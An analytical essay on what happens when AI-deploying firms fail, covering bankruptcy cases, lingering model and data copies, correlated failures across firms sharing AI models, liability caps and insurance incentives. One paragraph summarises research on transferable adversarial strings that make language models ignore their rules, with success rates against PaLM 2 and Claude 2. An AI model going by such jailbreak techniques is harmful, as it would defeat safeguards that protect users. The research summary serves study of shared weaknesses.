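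Destroying a bankrupt company's model leaves less to sell to pay its creditors. Suppose the dosing company's faulty system is worth $6 million to a buyer who may run it as it is, $3 million to one who must repair and retest it first, and nothing if a regulator orders its destruction. The injured patients are creditors, so the unsafe sale would pay them the most. A court that raises as much money as possible for past victims may therefore put future victims at risk. Future victims have no claim yet, and no one represents them in court unless a regulator takes part.

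### 23andMe

In 2023, hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. The hackers used those accounts to copy details about 6.9 million people, because customers could choose to share information with their genetic relatives. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025.

The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million, but a nonprofit controlled by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, then outbid it with $305 million. In the end, most of the assets sold for $302.5 million and a telehealth business for another $2.5 million, according to *Chrome Holding updates on bankruptcy proceedings and monthly reports*. (Chrome is the name the old company took after the sale.) Wojcicki had been chief executive at the time of the breach, so the failure did not remove the person in charge. The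 nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. About 15% of customers asked for deletion in the months after the filing, a stronger reaction than most studies of data breaches would predict.

The bankruptcy plan set aside $46.75 million for victims of the breach:

$46.75 million ÷ 6.9 million people ≈ $6.78 per person exposed

Nobody was likely to receive exactly $6.78, because not everyone exposed was a claimant. Some lived outside the United States, and most people entitled to a share of such a settlement never claim it. If one exposed person in ten had claimed, the average payment would have been about $68 before lawyers' fees. Still, $6.78 is a fair measure of what the breach cost the company in compensation per exposed person, and it is more than victims usually get from a bankrupt firm. American Medical Collection Agency, the bill collector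 that failed after its own breach, had less than 50 cents in total assets for each person affected.

California also sought money from what remained of 23andMe. Paul, Weiss (2026) reported that on July 10, 2026, the bankruptcy court enforced the plan's injunction against the state, barring its claims for money. A $6 million settlement followed in October, equal to 87 cents for each person exposed. California therefore faced the same obstacle as an ordinary creditor, despite its many lawyers and large number of affected residents.

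### Coal companies that mined on

Character.AI and 23andMe are two recent cases, and both had been losing money for reasons unrelated to safety. The coal industry has a longer record. American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to pay for some retired miners' health care. In *Bankruptcy as Bailout* (2019), Joshua Macey and Jackson Salovaara calculated that four of the largest coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion of environmental and retiree obligations between 2012 and 2017. Most of the mining continued, and companies that had recently been bankrupt produced almost half of the country's coal.

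Macey and Salovaara found that companies often moved obligations such as retirees' health care into subsidiaries or new companies that had too little money to meet them. In 2007 Peabody Energy spun off Patriot Coal with about 13% of Peabody's coal reserves and 40% of its retiree health care obligations. Patriot later acquired another company with many retirees, then went bankrupt in 2012 and again in 2015. Most of the retirees who depended on Patriot had never worked for it.

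Bankruptcy can give a firm an advantage over rivals that still pay their old obligations, which is the opposite of what believers in market discipline expect. Suppose two companies can each mine coal for $35 a ton and sell it for $40, but each owes $6 a ton for old obligations. Both lose $1 a ton. If one sheds the $6 in bankruptcy, it makes $5 a ton and can cut its price to $37. The other, still paying its obligations, would lose $4 a ton at that price and might be the one that closes. Alchian's selection would still be at work, but it would favor the firm that had been through bankruptcy.

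Someone has to pay for the obligations the coal companies shed. In 2017 Congress took over health care for more than 22,000 retired miners, so some of the loss went to taxpayers. In any single case, the companies' defenders can reasonably point out that cheap natural gas was ruining the company anyway, and that liquidation might have left the miners with even less.

### Mass torts

A mass tort is a wrong that injures many people in much the same way. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It was still solvent by ordinary accounting but expected enormous mass tort claims from people who were not yet ill. Its reorganization put most of the company's shares in a trust for victims, and the company kept selling other building materials. The trust soon ran short of money. It cut payments to ten cents on the dollar in the 1990s and later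 to about five.

The trust also kept money for people who fell ill decades later, which ordinary lawsuits could not do. Other asbestos companies copied the arrangement. By 2010 such trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office, or an average of $5,300 each.

Bankruptcy can also attract companies in no danger of failing. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for talcum powder, which tens of thousands of people blame for their cancers, into a new subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy two days later. The company denies that its talc causes cancer. An appeals court ended the case in 2023 because the subsidiary, which could call on about $61.5 billion from its parent and another group company, was not in financial distress. Judges rejected two further attempts. A rich AI developer that tried this would face the same obstacle,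 at least in courts that follow the same reasoning.

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of it in roughly a decade. Under the company's plan, the family would pay up to $6 billion, and in return no one could sue them over opioids, not even victims who had not agreed to the plan. Individual victims would get between $3,500 and $48,000 before legal fees. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the bankruptcy statute does not allow a plan to shield people who are not bankrupt from claims without the claimants' consent.

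The limit has exceptions. A 1994 statute allows similar protection in asbestos cases, and victims can still agree to give up their claims. Purdue's victims probably did better because of the ruling, though they waited longer. In November 2025, a judge approved a new plan under which the family would pay up to $7 billion and people who rejected the deal could still sue. The business survived in this case too, because the plan transferred it to a new company that would keep making opioid medicines and use its profits to fight addiction.

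### Claims that survive

If the dosing company files for bankruptcy and sells its software free and clear, claims connected with the software meet different fates:

| Claim or order | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|
| Compensation for an injury before the sale | The patient gets a share of what is left of the old company, and in most courts nothing from the buyer |
| Compensation for an injury after the sale | The patient has a new claim against the buyer |
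| A fine for past conduct | It ranks below ordinary claims in a liquidation |
| An order to repair the system or switch it off | A regulator can enforce it during the bankruptcy, and can seek a new one against the buyer |
| A claim against the clinic, the model provider or a careless manager | It continues unless the patient agrees to give it up |
| A suit to recover money the owners took out | The trustee or the company brings it for the benefit of all creditors |

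Regulators' orders are the most useful of these for stopping further harm. A federal statute requires a company that operates in bankruptcy to obey state law, so neither Character.AI nor its buyer can use Chapter 11 to avoid rules on companion chatbots. But an order is sometimes hard to distinguish from a debt. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court let a polluter discharge a cleanup order because the state had already taken over the site and wanted only money from him. An order to switch off the dosing system costs little to obey and would almost certainly survive bankruptcy. An order to find and examine 10,000 patients would be harder to enforce because it requires paying doctors.

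For people who need compensation, the most valuable claims are those against third parties. Google, for example, was part of the January settlement, and Kentucky's complaint names both of Character.AI's founders personally. After *Harrington*, a bankrupt deployer ordinarily cannot use its bankruptcy to shield its founders or model provider from victims' claims unless the victims consent. The victims still have to prove their case against each defendant.

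### Getting back money that left early

Besides undoing recent payments, a trustee can often recover older ones as fraudulent transfers. A court can undo such a payment even if nobody lied, as long as the company got too little in return and was either insolvent at the time or left with too little money for its business. Federal law covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws, which a trustee can also use, typically cover four years.

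The largest success involved Kerr-McGee, an energy company that had polluted sites across the United States for decades. It moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left the old environmental debts with Tronox, a chemical company it spun off in 2006. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. Its creditors and the US government sued, and in 2014 Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, agreed to pay $5.15 billion, including about $4.4 billion for cleanups and environmental claims. Peabody also agreed in 2013 to pay $310 million toward the health care of retirees it had passed to Patriot.

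These recoveries matter for Shavell's model because owners who expect to return the money stand to lose more than what is left in the company. But the Tronox case took more than five years and required a solvent defendant and a government willing to pay lawyers to fight it.

Whether Character.AI's buyout of its investors can be challenged may depend heavily on dates. The company announced the deal with Google on August 2, 2024, and filed for bankruptcy two years and ten weeks later. A payment made on the day of the announcement would fall just outside the two-year federal limit but within the four years that many states allow. A challenger would have to show that the buyout left Character.AI insolvent or with too little money for its business, which is harder to show because the company stayed open for another two years. Federal law also protects many payments for shares if they pass through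 a bank or similar institution.

A bankrupt company can also sell its rights to sue, like any other asset. Disney would pay $20 million for its license and "certain Company claims", meaning rights to sue that now belong to Character.AI. Selling such rights may be a sensible way to raise cash quickly, but creditors lose if the company sells a valuable claim cheaply, especially to someone it could have sued.

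### The defense of bankruptcy

None of these cases shows that victims would have done better without bankruptcy. Suppose the dosing company has $1 million left for 160 patients, each of whom has lost $100,000. If they sued separately, the first ten to win would take everything and the other 150 would get nothing. In bankruptcy each gets $6,250, less the costs of the case. The total is no larger, but a patient too ill to hire a lawyer quickly still gets a share. The four dissenting justices in *Harrington* made a similar argument about Purdue, fearing that without a collective settlement the first few large plaintiffs could exhaust the available money.

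Keeping the product running can also help victims. A working app with millions of users is worth more than a list of accounts and some trained models, and the extra money goes to creditors, including victims with claims. Bidding raised the cash offer for Character.AI's platform from $10 million to $24.7 million. 23andMe sold for $305 million, and liquidating its laboratories and freezers would very likely have raised less.

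A bankruptcy is also more public than most business failures. Character.AI could have sold its app privately in 2025 without disclosing what it spent on computing or who was buying. In bankruptcy it had to disclose both, the US Trustee (the government official who oversees such cases) appointed a privacy ombudsman, and 42 attorneys general could take their complaints to a court. This openness probably helped keep children's accounts out of the sale. But the company was losing so much money each month that the court allowed only 50 days between the filing and the auction, which left little time to find out whose conversations a model contains.

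The defense is a good answer to how a failed company should divide its remaining money, but it does not make failure a safeguard. Equal treatment did not make 23andMe's $46.75 million adequate compensation for a permanent loss of genetic privacy, and perhaps no amount could be. None of these procedures required a new owner to show that the product was safe before taking it over.

### Copies

A factory stops polluting when it closes, even if its waste remains, but a failed firm's software and data can keep causing harm because other people may already have copies. Criminals still had files from National Public Data, a background-check firm, after it closed, and no court order to the bankrupt company can retrieve them. Nor can a court order to 23andMe retrieve the details that hackers copied from it, and people cannot replace their ancestry as they would a stolen credit card.

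Character.AI's technology had also spread before the company failed. Google got a license to its models in 2024, and Disney is buying a permanent license. More recently, Character.AI had adapted open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. Those models remain available whatever the judge decides, so a developer could use one to build a similar companion app without buying anything from Character.AI. Closing one app does not remove any danger that comes from the underlying model.

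A product that runs only on the company's own servers is easier to shut down. In December 2024 Embodied, a California company, ran out of money and warned parents that Moxie, its $800 talking robot for children, would soon stop working because it depended on AI that ran online. Embodied then released software that let owners run the robot themselves. Parents whose children were attached to Moxie were grateful, but if the robot had been giving dangerous advice, the software would have let it keep doing so with no company left to correct it.

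Losing the company that maintains a product can also be dangerous. More than 350 people received retinal implants from Second Sight, an American company that nearly closed in 2020 and stopped supporting the implants, leaving blind patients with obsolete electronics in their eyes. If the dosing company had installed its software on clinics' own computers, the clinics could keep following the software's advice after the company closed. When someone found the next fault, there would be no engineers to fix it and perhaps no complete list of clinics to warn.

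## Whether firms using the same model fail together

Deployers can get into trouble at the same time in three ways. Their provider can go offline, which stops every product built on its model. An attacker can find one flaw that all their systems share. Their AI systems can also make the same mistakes, even when the deployers chose different providers.

The number of deployers that one provider could cause to fail depends on how concentrated the market is. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to large language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, though these shares change quickly. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares give 2,770, and American antitrust guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Windows alone scored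 more than 8,800 when Geer and colleagues warned about its dominance in 2003. A fault at one AI provider would therefore affect a large minority of business users, whereas a Windows worm could reach nearly all of them. A single industry may be more concentrated than the whole market, but outsiders rarely know which model each hiring tool or dosing service uses.

### When a supplier stops working

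AI providers have outages fairly often, and most are short. On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring tool overloaded the system that manages OpenAI's servers, leaving ChatGPT and the service that businesses build on unavailable or badly impaired for more than four hours. A second provider is a good backup during an outage, unless both providers depend on the same supplier. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, interrupted access to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

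A model can also stay online and get worse. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over several weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. For customers using the same model through Amazon's cloud, that bug never misdirected more than 0.18% of requests. Deployers that share a model therefore do not necessarily share every fault in how it runs.

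The best-measured case of a supplier's failure comes from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update disabled about 8.5 million devices before CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. It disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including all the airlines and roughly 75% of the top healthcare organizations and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Competitors were disrupted at the same time, which is the concern behind the third position.

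Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Affected companies lost an average of $44 million each, with industry averages ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* lists Parametrix's estimates of total losses as $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel.

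Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Large companies usually bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policies had low limits compared with what such an outage can cost. Estimates from the broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeler CyberCube, reported by Gorelick (2024), also left the vast majority of the damage uninsured, so customers bore most of the loss from CrowdStrike's mistake.

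The outage hurt some firms more than others. Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million, more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all airlines. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. A shared fault can still reveal which companies were badly prepared, and passengers stranded by Delta could see other airlines flying again.

### One flaw that works everywhere

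In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, later called NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The program then spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) traces how losses spread from the companies NotPetya hit directly to their customers. The customers' combined profits fell by about four times as much, although most had probably never heard of M.E.Doc. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Many customers used cash reserves and bank loans to get through the disruption, and some later changed suppliers.

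Based on these results, counting only the AI deployers that a fault disables could miss most of the damage, because the hospitals and shops that depend on them also lose money. Alternative suppliers reduced customers' losses in 2017 because many of them were not infected. If the alternatives all ran on the same AI model, customers' losses would probably be larger.

A flaw can also be almost universal and do little damage. PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif found a way to do it, with help from AI. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade and let an attacker run commands on a server without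 logging in. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21.

The mass break-ins that many people expected had not happened by October 26. The next day, Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed some attacks, but that researchers still saw no sign of mass exploitation. Damage on a smaller scale soon came to light. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described a campaign against targets in four countries that compromised 24 firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) appears to describe the same campaign, but counts 25 servers and attributes the campaign to a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI.

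In November a related flaw reopened the same line of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). By December 3, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the outcome would look much the same whether site owners had installed the fix in time or the flaws had been harder to exploit than people feared. Either way, the PHP case is evidence against assuming that a shared weakness will lead to a shared disaster. The maintainers learned of the flaws before most criminals did, and one repair protected everyone who installed it.

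AI models have a version of this problem, since a message that tricks one model into ignoring its rules may also trick others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used small, freely available models to find strings of apparent nonsense that had this effect. The same kind of string worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of attempts, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. Those models are now obsolete, and the result mainly shows how much providers can differ in their protection against a shared attack.

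### The same mistakes from different models

The third kind of failure can happen without an outage or an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. The paper also used 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions, based on 1,800 pairs.

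When two models both got a question on HELM wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models of similar size or with the same underlying design. But accuracy mattered more on HELM. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had an expected rate of about 74%, compared with 60% for two models of average accuracy. Competition among providers may therefore not produce much variety, since deployers that look for the best model will tend to end up with models that make similar mistakes.

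Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of its list. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20 ≈ 0.003). When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get none. Using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left far more applicants without interviews than random ranking would.

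Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. When Kim and colleagues limited each applicant in the simulation to one job, sharing a model also helped the successful applicants get employers they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, changing provider made almost no difference, with an average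 correlation of 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Google models.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models missed 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs would predict. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be between 3% and 8%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern. All nine of its models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

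How much models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from older models by three providers and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

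### Hard questions or similar models

AI models might fail together because some questions are hard for all of them, just as two students who have never met will both do badly on the hardest questions in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboards used in an earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg had also worked on. They estimated how hard each question was and checked whether the models still agreed more than its difficulty would explain. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than difficulty would predict.

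This does not settle the matter, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the calculation will treat the questions in it as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when analyzed alone and similar only after other companies' models were added to the comparison. They could not tell which explanation was right for HELM.

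The remedy depends heavily on why the models fail together. If some cases are hard for any model, deployers should learn to recognize them and send them to a doctor. If the models share a blind spot that people do not have, more variety in how companies train them could help. The difference hardly matters to a patient who gets the wrong dose, since a second service would probably have given the same advice in either case.

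The insurance industry has started to worry about both reasons firms might fail together. *The AI resilience challenge*, published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in November 2026, distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration is dependence on a common provider, model or piece of infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, assumptions or design, even without a common provider. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warned that failures could spread across whole industries as a result. On this account, a company that switches providers reduces its concentration risk but may still face correlation risk.

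Zurich's research consisted of 50 interviews, 36 of them with its own executives, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) points out that the research did not measure how often shared failures happen or what they cost. It is therefore good evidence of what one large insurer fears, but the experiments on models are better evidence that the fear is reasonable. The research also goes beyond those experiments in suggesting that the pattern may first show up in complaints and lawsuits against unrelated companies. Errors could therefore build up for years, and the companies could still face the costs at the same time.

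### What makes failures less alike

A deployer can have a second model check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often both will be wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the dosing company's model is wrong in 10% of difficult cases. The table applies the formula to several possible checkers, using correlations from the studies above and from Gorbett and colleagues. The pharmacist's figures are assumptions.

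| Checker | Checker's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated system | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| A model from a different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| A model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| A leading model, if its errors match as closely as in Hossain's test | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| A pharmacist | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |

The pharmacist makes twice as many mistakes as the leading model but lets about half as many bad doses through, because the pharmacist and the model make mistakes on different patients. This works only if the pharmacist calculates the dose independently. A pharmacist who glances at the screen and clicks "approve" will make almost exactly the same errors as the model.

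Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a checker from a different model family did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. They tested 15 freely available models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual accuracy varied so much that it mattered more than their family.

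Deployers may not avoid shared errors by writing their own instructions to a model, called prompts. Hossain and colleagues tested two styles of prompt on five small models, and changing the style made no difference to the correlation. Copying a prompt may still add to shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that one model's errors on different questions were linked when the questions shared a set of worked examples or a random starting number, and otherwise showed no detectable link. Deployers that copy the same worked examples from a provider's guide could therefore be making the same mistakes.

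Mixing strong and weak models did produce variety in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of 0.07. But the mixed group was less accurate on one test, where a vote among eleven mixed models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among the three leading models from different companies. A simpler option for the dosing company is a fixed rule in ordinary software that blocks any dose above the approved maximum. There is no reason to expect this rule to fail on the same patients as a language model, though it cannot catch a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient.

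The timing of updates can matter as much as the variety of models in use. CrowdStrike's update reached everyone at once, and the company has since begun releasing such updates in stages. If a model provider gave a faulty update to 10 of 1,000 deployers first, and the fault was found within days, before the wider release, a $10 million loss at each would total $100 million instead of $10 billion. Many providers also let business customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model for a while. But waiting is the wrong response to a flaw like PHP2Shell, which was already in everybody's software and left the slowest to update most exposed.

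### How contracts divide a shared loss

When a provider's mistake costs its customers money, how much they can recover usually depends on the contract. CrowdStrike's lawyer told Delta that its liability under their contract was in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of the $500 million Delta said it had lost. The Society of Actuaries quotes CNN as saying that customers might recover "a mere fraction" of the damages they claimed. Contractual caps on liability often do not apply to gross negligence, or extreme carelessness, and Delta sued on that basis. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead.

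AI providers' standard terms are similar. OpenAI and Anthropic have both capped their liability to a business customer at roughly the fees it paid over the previous year and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. A very large customer may negotiate a higher cap, but a small one generally has to accept the standard terms.

Suppose the dosing company pays its provider $300,000 a year, and a fault in the model leads to $10 million in claims from patients. Under its contract, the company can recover at most $300,000 from the provider. If a thousand deployers have the same contract and the same loss, the provider owes them $300 million of the $10 billion total, or 3%, even though it is the only company able to fix the fault for everyone. The deployers bear the other 97%, and patients bear whatever the deployers cannot pay.

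The cap does not stop patients from suing the provider directly. But providers' terms commonly include an indemnity, a promise by the deployer to cover certain claims that arise from its product. A provider that pays the patients could then seek reimbursement from the dosing company, but if that company is bankrupt, the provider will recover little. A provider that rents its model to many thinly funded companies therefore risks larger losses than its contracts suggest, and has some reason to ask whether those companies are insured.

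Providers will accept a risk that many customers share when those customers insist. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output, even though a single court ruling could affect thousands of customers. They have made no comparable general promise about injuries. Users of free software may have nobody to negotiate with. PHP's license disclaims responsibility for damage, so a business that lost money through PHP2Shell had no supplier to share the cost.

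### Whether shared losses close firms

None of the Fortune 500 companies closed because of the CrowdStrike outage. The average loss was $44 million, which would be about 0.6% of annual revenue even for the smallest company on the list. Maersk, Merck and FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars to NotPetya and stayed in business. Nobody seems to have counted closures among the smaller businesses that either event disrupted, though these would have been the most likely to fail.

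CrowdStrike survived as well. Its share price fell by more than a third in two weeks but recovered within months, and it reported keeping 97% of its customers' subscription revenue. It offered discounts and extra products to customers who stayed, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and expensive. A clinic chain that had built its records system around one AI model might be as reluctant to switch models as CrowdStrike's customers were to switch software.

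A shared failure may even protect deployers. If every dosing service gives the same bad advice, clinics that compare them will find that they agree and may assume they are accurate. Even after the fault becomes known, a deployer loses customers only if clinics stop using dosing software. Careless deployers stay in the market alongside those that took every reasonable precaution.

Damages work differently, because a court can hold a company liable whatever its rivals did. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but the court said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A dosing service could not escape liability simply by showing that its competitors had skipped the same tests. If patients could prove what had happened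 to them, lawsuits over one fault could bankrupt many small deployers, including some that had kept all their customers.

Businesses can also run out of cash before anyone sues. In February 2024, criminals shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that processes insurance claims for much of American medicine. The disruption lasted for weeks, and medical practices that had done nothing wrong could not get paid. In an American Medical Association survey that spring, 80% of responding practices had lost revenue and 55% had used their owners' personal money to cover expenses, though the worst-hit practices were probably the most likely to respond.

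UnitedHealth advanced about $9 billion to healthcare providers, which must have kept some of them open. It could afford to, and the government was pressing it to help. An AI provider whose model had failed would not have to make such loans to its deployers under the usual contracts, and it might need the cash itself.

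## Whether insurance can replace the assets a firm lacks

The dosing company cannot pay for $100 million of harm with $10 million in assets, but it could pay an insurer to cover some of the difference. Under liability insurance, a company pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays the damages the company owes, up to a limit. Under standard American policies, the policyholder's bankruptcy does not release the insurer, so the insurance money can still be available after the company fails. An insurer also has a reason to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them.

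### How a premium can make a company careful

The company's tests cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. Suppose it buys a $25 million policy with a premium equal to the expected payout. The yearly premium is $1.25 million without the tests and $250,000 with them, so testing saves the company $1 million in premiums. Testing also reduces the expected loss of the company's own assets by $400,000 a year, as it would without insurance. The total saving of $1.4 million exceeds the cost of the tests, so the company buys them.

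This works only if the insurer knows whether the company tests. The table compares the dosing company with a richer one that could do the same harm.

| Company's assets | Insurance | Yearly saving from testing ($ million) | Buys the $1 million tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | 0.4 | No |
| $10 million | $25 million, same premium either way | 0.4 | No |
| $10 million | $25 million, cheaper with tests | 1.4 | Yes |
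| $100 million | None | 4.0 | Yes |
| $100 million | $100 million, same premium either way | 0 | No |
| $100 million | $100 million, cheaper with tests | 4.0 | Yes |

The fifth row shows moral hazard. The rich company would test its system if it had no insurance, but it stops testing once the insurer bears the whole loss and charges the same premium whether or not the company tests. Insurance can therefore help most when companies are poor, but it can make rich companies less careful.

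The $25 million policy improves the company's behavior more than it helps the victims. After a disaster, the patients could collect $35 million from the insurer and the company together, which would leave $65 million of their losses uncompensated.

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argued that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work, sometimes better than the regulator. An insurer sees thousands of claims, so it can learn which precautions go with fewer accidents. Unlike a government inspector, it loses money when it guesses wrong. It can charge careless companies more, make them pay the first part of each loss, inspect them, teach them, or refuse to cover them.

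Other scholars doubt that insurers do this reliably. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the failures they cite: insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information instead of preventing harm.

There is evidence that insurance can reduce harm and evidence that it can increase it. American filling stations store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into groundwater, and many states ran funds that paid for cleanups without charging more for riskier tanks. After Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, station owners had to buy private insurance priced according to the condition of their tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. But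 Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that car insurance led to more traffic deaths.

The difference may be that an insurer can check a tank's age and construction from records but cannot observe a driver's attention. AI deployers are somewhere in between, because an insurer can ask for test results, but these may be out of date as soon as the provider updates the model.

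### Why the companies that most need insurance do not buy it

Even a fairly priced policy would cost the dosing company more than it saves. Without insurance or testing, the company loses an average of $500,000 a year to accidents. With the $25 million policy, it would pay $1 million for tests and $250,000 for the premium, and would still lose an average of $100,000 of its own money, for a total of $1.35 million. Shavell's result that judgment-proof companies buy too little insurance therefore still holds when the insurer rewards testing. The company will buy the policy only if its customers or the law require it.

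In Trout's framework, an uninsured company may be careless because it has too few assets, but also because it is racing for customers, hopes for a government rescue, or has overconfident founders. Insurance can reduce harm only where such a problem exists, and the size of the reduction depends on the policyholder, the kind of risk, the insurer, and the competition between insurers.

Trout expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophes that hurt strangers, and smaller for minor accidents and those that hurt a company's own customers, because lost sales already discourage them. This fits the share-price studies, in which companies that hurt outsiders seemed to lose little beyond their legal penalties. But catastrophes are also the risks for which insurers have the fewest past claims to learn from.

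Trout concludes that insurance could make the developers of the most advanced models noticeably safer, but will not unless governments intervene. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

### What cyber-insurance has done for security

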